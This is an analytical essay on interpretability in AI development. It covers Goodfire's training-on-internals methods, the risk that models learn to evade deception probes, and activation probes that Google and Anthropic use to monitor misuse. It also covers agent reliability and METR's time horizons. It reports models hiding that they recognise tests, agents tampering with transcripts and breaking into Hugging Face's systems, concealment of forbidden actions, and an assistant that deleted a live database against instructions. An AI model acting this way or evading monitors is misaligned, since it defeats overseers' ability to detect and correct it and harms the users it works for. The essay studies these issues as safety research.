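How much Goodfire's plan matters for AI development depends partly on who its customers are. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a critic worried that Goodfire would be paid to help the leading AI companies train on model internals. The post's author, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, thought this would be a bad business because there are only about five such companies, and any of them could rediscover the methods for perhaps $25 million or less. Smaller companies that fine-tune open models seemed more promising as customers.

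OpenAI has since shown much more interest than that. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own terms.

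That same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. The announced work includes monitoring training runs but not training models on what the monitor detects. But the critic was right that a leading developer would want Goodfire's tools.

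### Teaching a model to hide

Many safety researchers object to training on interpretability signals at all. Suppose training penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by deceiving in a way the probe misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz later called the practice "the most forbidden technique".

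If the model learned to hide deception from the probe, the safety benefit would disappear but much of the usefulness would remain. Training would still have rewarded the model for pleasing customers and finishing tasks, so the product could keep selling well. An auditor who ran the probe would find no deception and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe. Developers could be worse off than if they had never used the probe in training, because they would trust the model more.

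A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explained why internals deserve special protection. Developers who train a model on its final answers can still check its written reasoning for problems that don't show in the answers. If they also train on the reasoning, they can still check the activations. If they train on the activations too, they have no deeper level left to check.

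The post argues that all training optimises for an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internals are more fragile than behaviour. Its author also questions how much there is to lose, since he or she does not yet trust any lie detector. This is a fair point about today's tools, but a poor reason to damage tools that might work later.

The author also guesses that training on internals purely for performance may harm auditing less than training on them for safety. Auditors need to detect deception, so a model that learns to evade a deception probe is a serious problem, while evading a probe for untidy code matters much less. If this guess is right, some of the best-intentioned uses carry the greatest risk. Training against cheating is an awkward case because it makes a model both safer and more useful, but might also make deception in general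 harder to detect.

### Keeping some tools for testing

McGrath takes the objection seriously and suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Tools for training have to use little compute, because they run on every example. Sparse autoencoders would suit this. Tools for testing can be slow, because a developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release. They could include AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length, and language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

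This works only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. Suppose a testing tool normally catches 80% of deceptive models. If training against a probe doesn't affect the testing tool, it still catches 80%. But if the probe and the testing tool rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, a model that escapes the probe may also escape the test, and the detection rate could be close to 0. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share such an assumption, and that the whole proposal is still hypothetical. *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* takes a similar position, accepting training on internals under certain conditions, provided that developers keep some measures uncorrelated with the ones they train on.

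McGrath's other reply is the hallucination experiment, where the probes still worked after billions of words and word fragments of reinforcement learning. The frozen copy is one likely reason. Another lies in how reinforcement learning uses a reward. In a common type of algorithm, the change to the weights is proportional to

R(y) · ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing response y, R(y) is the reward, and ∇ marks the gradient. The probe affects only R(y), a single number that makes the response more or less likely. The formula contains no term that pushes the model to write the same response with different activations. A developer who instead runs backpropagation through the probe itself gives the model exactly that push.

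The model can still learn to write text that the probe misses, and researchers have seen this happen. *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* suggests that whether it happens depends largely on how easily the model can find an honest way to earn the reward. With hallucinations this is easy, because the model can state the facts it has learned and admit uncertainty about the rest. If deceiving its developers earned a model much more reward, training would push it harder to evade the probe. Goodfire's result is therefore encouraging about reducing made-up facts, but it is weak evidence about deliberate deception.

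### Byrnes's defence of a different design

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) defends a version of the idea that Goodfire is not using. Byrnes agrees completely with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward attempts to train language models this way, but he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same obvious flaw.

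Byrnes uses compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear anything wrong. He concludes that the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs, much as a probe responds to activations. Yet people don't usually stop believing their friends are suffering just to avoid the bad feeling.

Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In a simplified version of his model, a list of numbers b represents a thought or plan, and the brain judges how desirable it is by calculating w · b, where w is a set of learned weights. Rewards change w, while b changes based on whether predictions come true. The reward system reads b but doesn't directly change it, so it puts no direct pressure on beliefs to become harder to read. Language models lack this separation because the same training can change any of their weights.

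Eight days after McGrath's essay appeared, Byrnes added a correction about a system that already has two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the alarm. Rewards would not directly create the plan that avoids the alarm, but they would make it more common if the system happened to try it. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than the usual one and thinks it deserves more study.

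One commenter suggested imitating this in language models by applying interpretability rewards only to the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether such weights exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model worse. Until someone finds out, Byrnes's argument supports research into new designs but gives little reason to use Silico to train today's chatbots.

### Can good intentions settle the matter?

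Some people in AI safety worry that interpretability could help AI systems improve themselves until they become superintelligent. McGrath writes that he does not want this and that "Goodfire is not trying to do it". The company wants to make scientific discoveries. He thinks this requires tools for understanding specialised models such as AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, but not a general superintelligence. He presents intentional design as a way to speed up alignment research because other companies seem to be racing ahead.

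There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, and a company's intentions affect which problems it works on, how carefully it tests for side effects and which customers it turns away. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as a duty to make money. It reportedly refused to sell itself to OpenAI, which may mean it takes its independence seriously.

But Goodfire's promise not to build superintelligence covers only what Goodfire itself builds. Customers can buy its platform, Silico, to help a model learn from less data as well as to reduce made-up facts. If Silico helps a company train a stronger general model, that model will be just as capable whether Goodfire's aim was safer AI or larger profits. Similarly, Christiano developed RLHF for alignment, but it also helped make ChatGPT a success.

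A developer's intentions are therefore useful for predicting what it will do next, but not for classifying a tool that others control. Goodfire could enforce its intentions through its terms of sale. For example, it could offer monitoring without the training tools, or refuse to let customers use Silico to train general models above a certain size. Such limits would change what buyers can do, and therefore the answers to the three questions about performance, usefulness and the speed of AI development.

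Such limits do not work for published methods. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire wants to develop in public as much as possible, and described the hallucination paper as "a bit of a recipe". Outside researchers can use that recipe to check Goodfire's safety claims, and any company with enough computing power can use it to improve a product without agreeing to any limits.

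## Activation monitors in deployed models

Developers can use probes to monitor a model without training it on what the probes detect. Google and Anthropic have built probes that monitor deployed models and flag apparent requests for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. These probes don't change the model's weights, so its best performance stays the same. But they may affect whether a company releases the model, and to how many people.

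### How a probe watches a conversation

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but current training methods are not robust enough on their own, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A developer could have a second language model read every conversation, but this can double the cost if that model is as capable as the first.

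A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier because the model has already computed the activations the probe reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or word fragment, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

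The probe computes a score from the activations at each word or word fragment. One odd word can produce a high score in a harmless conversation, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over recent words. If the average crosses a threshold, the system passes the conversation to a slower, more accurate classifier.

The second check is necessary because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are attacks, and a probe catches 91% of them but wrongly flags 0.7% of the harmless prompts. It would catch 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so a company that refused every flagged prompt would refuse about 77 harmless ones for each attack it stopped.

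### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. When the researchers set the alarm threshold, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

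Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in prompts of up to a million words and word fragments, because a short harmful passage barely changed the average. Training on long prompts helped, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers instead designed a probe that averages over ten words or word fragments at a time and keeps the highest result:

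score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t.

Here vⱼ measures how harmful the text looks at position j, and αⱼ is the weight the probe gives that position. The real probe does this with ten sets of learned weights. Although the researchers trained it only on short prompts, it missed just 3% of the attacks in long ones. The table compares the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

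| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmful, short | Missed attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful, very long | Missed attack | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The probe was about as accurate as the language model on these prompts and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It missed 42% of a set of attacks written to avoid detection, while Gemini missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

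Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with Gemini, so that the probe classified the clear cases and Gemini classified the uncertain ones. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the lower cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes into public versions of Gemini, and the researchers report that their findings informed that work.

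### Anthropic's probe-assisted classifiers

Anthropic's system monitors both users' prompts and the model's answers to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check the prompts and answers. This increased the computation needed to run Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

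Cunningham and colleagues built a probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but harmful conversations often begin harmlessly. If every word counted equally in training, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the words that the probe scored as most harmful.

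The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which Anthropic had made from a smaller Claude model. The system then combined their scores:

final score = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

For example, a chemistry student's question might score 2 on the probe, marking it as suspicious, but −3 on the classifier. The weighted sum is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Combining the scores worked better than using either one alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

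Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems and paid testers to attack each one. They recorded a serious failure when an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Requests refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
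| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe made the system about eight times cheaper than the best version without one. The gain in security is less certain, because the failure rate in the last row is based on a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate in the row above, testers would have found only one or two serious failures in that many attempts.

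The probe also did not reduce refusals. In Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements, the two systems in the middle rows, which have no probes, refused slightly less than the one with a probe. The researchers contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but that drop must have come mostly from other improvements or from differences in how the two studies measured refusals. The 0.05% also includes any truly dangerous requests, so the rate of wrong refusals may be lower. They measured it over a month of real traffic without acting on the system's verdicts.

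### Monitoring agents

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) write in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that probes have spread slowly because they tend to be less accurate than language models, often can't tell a harmful request from the harmless reply that follows it, and are hard to fit into the software that runs large models.

A probe built by researchers at Reflection AI keeps a running memory of the conversation, which is useful for monitoring agents that carry out long series of actions on a computer. The researchers labeled over a million pieces of agents' work as harmful or harmless so that the probe could learn where the harm began. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. It slowed the main model's text generation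 by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra processor.

The comparison may favour the probe, because a language model supplied the labels and the probe had learned from labels of the same kind. A 5% false alarm rate would also be far too high for refusing ordinary customers' requests, although the harmless sessions in this test were harder to judge than typical traffic. Still, the result makes it less likely that monitors that use little compute will always need a language model to back them up.

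### Why two research teams changed direction

Five of the seven researchers behind the Gemini study had recently helped announce a change of direction for Google DeepMind's interpretability team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025). They wrote that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would now choose problems that matter for making AGI go well and measure its progress on tasks with testable results.

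One reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them and had predicted that classifiers built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better, which mostly turned out to be false. Another reason was that models had started to behave in ways worth investigating. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% in Anthropic's pre-release tests, but largely because the model recognised the tests. The rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, which they did without understanding most of what was happening inside the model.

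Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. The team used to pursue a complete understanding of neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

Lindsey's first concern is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A monitor that reads only text can miss a plan the model never writes down. An agent may also tamper with the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that the evaluator METR later found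 successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The team also has to find out why models misbehave. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining this behavior often requires knowing what the model was computing when it acted. Anthropic had already used interpretability this way when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training a model to explain Claude's activations in ordinary language, and reports cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

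Some researchers regret the change. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that researchers who demand a payoff within ten years will miss such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that methods will survive if they beat simpler tools on some measure, whether or not they explain anything.

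The change also makes interpretability more useful to product teams. A method that has to work on current models and beat simple alternatives already meets many of the requirements a company would set before adopting it. This makes the research more likely to speed up adoption, but it also means the safety benefit arrives sooner.

### Did safeguards get a model released?

Cheap monitors make a product more profitable. If Anthropic's original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and the probe-assisted version costs 3.5% as much, the added cost falls to under 1%. A company that spends $100 million a year running a model would save roughly $23 million. That saving is small compared with the revenue from a model that the company would otherwise not have released.

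Anthropic's releases in 2026 are the best available evidence that safeguards can make this difference. From April, the company gave only about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security specialists. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5's safeguards pass requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

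Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities to cause serious damage. The company made the safeguards cautious "to release the model both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told reporters that the company had wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could.

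Later that month, US export controls took both models off the market. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that they were back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had prompted the controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic admits that this classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, so the company evidently accepted a somewhat worse product in order to sell the models again.

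Benchmark scores show how safeguards can make a model less useful to its users. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software blog, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, even though the two models have identical weights. Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks had intervened in tasks that had nothing to do with attacks. A more accurate monitor could recover those points for Fable's users without making the underlying model more capable.

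It is unclear how much of Fable's protection came from reading activations. Classifiers that read only text can provide the same protection with more compute, and Anthropic had used them before. Anthropic's releases therefore support the claim that safeguards help a company release a model, but they don't show that interpretability was essential.

### What would have happened without the monitor?

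Monitors may not be to blame for adoption, because a company under commercial pressure might release the same model anyway, with less protection. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this some support. Henry quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitor it now uses on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had let capable agents work without that monitor, although this was in an internal test and not a public release.

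Whether a monitor reduces successful attacks overall can depend on what the company would have done without it. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on their company's model, the monitor reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. If the company would have released the model publicly anyway, a monitor this good prevents about 93% of the attacks that would have succeeded. If the company would have limited the model to a few trusted customers, the monitor makes a public release possible. Successful attacks then become more common if the public release attracts more than about 15 times as many attempts as the limited one. That could easily happen, since trusted customers have little reason to attempt attacks.

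A monitor's effect on AI development also depends on whether the company would have released the model without it. If so, the model brings in much the same revenue either way. If the monitor made the release possible, that release can attract investment and push competitors to hurry, as ChatGPT's did. But a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it for its own research, so the delay would slow the company's progress less than its sales.

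The timing of launches would help to settle which alternative is realistic. If companies regularly finish a model and then wait for its safeguards to reach a fixed standard, better monitors bring releases forward. If companies keep their launch dates and lower the standard to meet them, better monitors mainly reduce misuse. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. This fits both patterns, since the safeguards could have been holding up the launch or the date could already have been fixed. Anthropic's internal plans from that month would show which, especially any record of what it intended to do if the safeguards fell short.

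If developers with poor monitors release equally capable models as soon as those with good ones, monitors probably have little effect on release timing. Isolating the effect of interpretability would also require knowing whether a company had rejected text classifiers as too slow or expensive before it adopted probes. If it would have paid for classifiers had probes not been available, the probes saved it money but were not necessary for the release.

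## Reliability in AI agents and how it enters capability scores

Many deployed models now work as agents with little supervision. An agent's mistake on the tenth step of a hundred can spoil the remaining ninety, while a chatbot's mistake usually spoils one answer. A more reliable agent can therefore finish long tasks that a less reliable one almost never finishes, which makes it hard to improve an agent's reliability without also improving its capability.

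### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, so that one mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. The longest task it completes with probability q has

n = log q / log p

steps. The table applies this to three agents.

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
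|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score on a test of single steps. If steps fail independently and one failure ruins the task, the same change raises its success on 100-step tasks from 37% to 90%, and lets it handle tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Harding and Sharadin, who require reliable success for a capability, could say that the agent has gained one, even if it can't do any single step that it couldn't do before.

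How much greater reliability raises an agent's best obtainable performance depends on whether someone can check its steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a program detects every failed step and lets the agent try again once. If the two tries are independent, the agent gets through each step with probability 1 − 0.01² = 99.99%, and it finishes a 100-step task 99% of the time. A developer with this program has little to gain from a more reliable agent. If nobody can easily check the steps, retrying doesn't help, and greater reliability does raise the best performance a developer can get.

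### How real agents differ

Real agents' errors are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on very simple steps, looking up numbers and keeping a running sum, so failures couldn't come from bad planning or missing knowledge. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering removed it.

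The researchers also read through failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They estimated that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. These estimates are rough, because whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

Some parts of a task are also more fragile than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting extra blocks of text impaired the model's ability to maintain a counter across steps far more than its handling of each item.

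An agent can become more reliable by correcting its own mistakes. If the 99% agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, so it performs as well as the 99.9% agent.

### METR's time horizons

The evaluator METR measures how long a task agents can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each agent six times on every task. It fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

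log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where P is the agent's probability of success and t is the time a person needs. A higher α means a better agent, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which P is one half. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

Horizons have grown quickly. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at about 4 minutes, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot. It adds that some capabilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),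 which included much longer tasks.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

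Reliability is a large part of what the horizon measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. So anyone who says that longer horizons show rising capability is already counting reliability as part of capability.

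### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. A forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. The earlier o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6.

If agents failed only through independent slips, the ratio would be log 0.5 / log 0.8 = 3.1 for every agent, however reliable. The wider gap probably comes partly from differences between tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A wide gap can therefore mean that an agent is erratic, or that it is good at some kinds of work and bad at others.

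The gap is also weak evidence of whether newer models are more consistent. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, on almost all their measures, using the same β for every model predicted success on held-out tasks better than giving each model its own. With a shared β, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so both horizons grow in proportion, and a newer model is no more dependable on tasks near its limit than an older model was on tasks near its own.

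Many businesses need much more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on the method. For GPT-5, for example, extending the fitted curve through its two horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, while assuming a constant risk of failure per minute gives about 2 minutes. It may not be possible to tell from the data which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both kinds of curve on a set of maths and programming puzzles and found that they ranked the models in much the same way.

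### Reliability in real work

The gap seems even wider in AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how the company's agents perform in its research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

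Comparisons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If OpenAI's agents complete half of tasks that take two to three hours, their 50% horizon is 10 to 15 times their 80% horizon. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work.

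Impossible tasks may account for some of this gap, an objection Naam answers. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

Agents also do worse where a program can't check the result. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

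### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Success rates combine how much an agent can do with how dependably it does it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to separate the two. Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
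- Robustness: does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its chance of success?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how serious are the consequences?

They use twelve measures in all. The main one for consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while another has a 60% chance on every task. Both are 60% accurate, but the agent with fixed failures scores 1 for consistency and the other scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A developer can study the 40 fixed failures or keep the agent away from those tasks. With the other agent, nobody knows which task will go wrong next.

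This is why Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and developers keep making harder tests.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. They also rephrased the instructions and made tools fail on purpose.

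Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates more closely. But consistency remained low, and on GAIA the models got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Most handled broken tools well, but many still did worse on rephrased requests. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, so other designs might do better.

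The consistency score can also fall when an agent gets better. An agent that never solves a task has a consistency of 1 on that task, because it always fails. If its chance of success rises to 50%, its consistency drops to 0. This may partly explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute that result to large models having more ways to solve a problem. It also helps reconcile their results with METR's. An agent that makes fewer mistakes per step has higher accuracy and a longer time horizon, but Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to exclude accuracy.

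How much users gain from reliability depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. They expect measuring reliability to be "a basis for accelerating model development" and don't treat reliability as a rival to capabilities research.

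### What interpretability has contributed

A probe that detected an agent's mistakes as they happened could let the agent retry failed steps, even in work that no program can check. If it caught 90% of the mistakes and the agent fixed them, the 99% agent would again perform like the 99.9% one, which would be a large gain in capability on long tasks.

The closest existing example is the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues, whose system reduced unresolved false claims from about 17.5 to 7.4 in answers of about 64 claims. If each claim counts as a step, the original Gemma had an even chance of getting through about 2 steps without an error, and the full system has an even chance of getting through between 5 and 6. This is a useful improvement in a long answer, but an agent with that error rate could not finish a hundred-step task.

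The best direct comparisons between probes and methods that don't use the model's internals come from misuse monitoring. Reflection AI's probe caught more misuse than a language model that read the text, and Google's roughly matched one at a tiny fraction of the cost. But these probes were built to detect harmful requests and actions, and an accidental calculation error may leave a less clear trace in the activations, or none.

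Interpretability can also help before a model is in use, by tracing bad behaviour to the training data that caused it, as Goodfire did with Olmo. The June 2026 study behind that work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, aims to identify such data before training starts.

A developer can also find the examples responsible without looking inside the model, by removing one group of them, training again and comparing the results. This gives convincing evidence of what the group does, but testing 50 groups takes 50 extra training runs. Having a language model read the pairs and describe what the preferred answers have in common takes less compute. To show that interpretability adds something, researchers would have to compare its predictions with the language model's and check both against a few full training runs.

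Debugging an individual failure is harder. Goodfire gives the example of a ChatGPT update that was sycophantic. Before its release, OpenAI's expert testers had noticed from talking to the model that it felt "off". Goodfire thinks interpretability tools might have let OpenAI trace this impression to a cause. This is plausible, but the testers noticed the problem without such tools, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Better evidence might have changed that decision, or OpenAI might have ignored it too.

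### Rare and severe failures

Interpretability may be most useful against failures that are too rare to find by ordinary testing. If a failure happens with probability p on each run, a tester needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs to find. In May 2026, Goodfire announced a study by Aranguri and Pernice, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the model, so 30 times fewer would reduce the 30,000 runs to 1,000.

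This would let testers use far fewer runs, but they can also save runs by searching for prompts that provoke the failure, or by estimating its rate from milder failures that happen more often. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of runs and check its predictions against the failures that appear once many people use the model.

Rare, severe failures can become less common while ordinary mistakes stay just as frequent. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks, fails harmlessly at 9.9%, and does serious damage in 0.1%. A monitor that halts nine in ten of the damaging runs reduces them from 1,000 to 100 per million tasks. The success rate remains 90%, so neither an accuracy score nor a time horizon would change.

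Conversely, better training might raise the success rate to 95% by halving the harmless failures, but leave all 1,000 damaging runs. Those runs may have causes that practice at ordinary tasks doesn't address, such as an attack or a model's tendency to ignore instructions. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to. Getting better at writing code would not by itself make such an assistant follow instructions.

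They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a few disasters. Similarly, Ngo uses worst-case behaviour to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research. But many damaging failures are ordinary mistakes that happened where the stakes were high. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and an agent better with numbers would probably do this less often.

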